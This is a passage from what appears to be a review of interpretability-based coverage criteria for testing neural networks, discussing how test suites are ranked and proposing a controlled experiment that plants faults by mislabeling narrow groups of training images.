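The lists in the table are not random samples, and a suite of routine tests could rank above one with more unusual cases if the list favours common behaviours. This bias matters less if the tester cares about only one kind of behaviour. Wei and colleagues build RACC on this idea, arguing that safety requirements vary with the situation, so testers should choose calibration prompts for the harms they care about. RACC's higher scores for suites with more categories of harm support the argument, as long as every suite is scored with the same list.

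Rankings may also be more stable than the sets of components they are based on. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how it represented attention heads. They warn that the extractions may still have found different components. They ranked training conditions rather than test suites, so nobody yet knows whether rankings of suites are equally stable.

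### A fair test

Xie and colleagues ran part of the necessary experiment when they added known failures to suites of a fixed size. But they counted failing images rather than separate faults, so a suite with 100 failures from one cause would score higher than one with ten failures from ten causes.

A better experiment would plant faults. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that artificial faults are as hard to detect as real ones, and they ask whether changing a weight is equivalent to failing to learn a feature. Instead of changing weights, researchers could mislabel narrow groups of training images, such as trucks at dusk, and confirm that the trained network makes the intended mistakes. They should also include groups of naturally occurring errors, in case the planted ones are unrepresentative.

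The faults must be rare enough for suites to differ in how many they find. If each of 20 faults affects 0.2 percent of the available images, a random suite of 500 images has a 63 percent chance of triggering any particular fault and finds between 12 and 13 of them on average. If each affected 2 percent, nearly every suite would find all 20, and no criterion could predict which suite was better.

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

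1. Fix the list of targets and all settings before building any test suites.
2. Build several hundred suites of 500 images, some varied and some repetitive.
3. Score each suite with the criterion, and count the distinct faults it finds.
4. Score the suites again with many random lists of components, matched to the original in number, layer and typical activation.
5. Score them with simpler rivals, such as the number of predicted classes and the variety of the images as measured by a separate network.
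6. Repeat the scoring with a second interpretability method, then repeat the whole experiment on retrained networks.

If random components predict the number of faults equally well, the interpretation has added nothing. If the variety of the images predicts it equally well, testers don't need access to the network's internals. If the second method ranks the suites differently, a score is meaningful only together with the method that produced the list. Researchers should also let each criterion choose tests one at a time from a common pool, because coverage may be more useful for choosing the next test than for grading a finished suite.

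None of the studies behind the five criteria combines these controls. Li and colleagues came closest when they compared FAC's selected features with random ones, but that comparison concerned training data. Guo and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation among the field's open problems. A shared set of networks with planted faults would let researchers fairly compare all five criteria, or at least those that suit the same kind of model.
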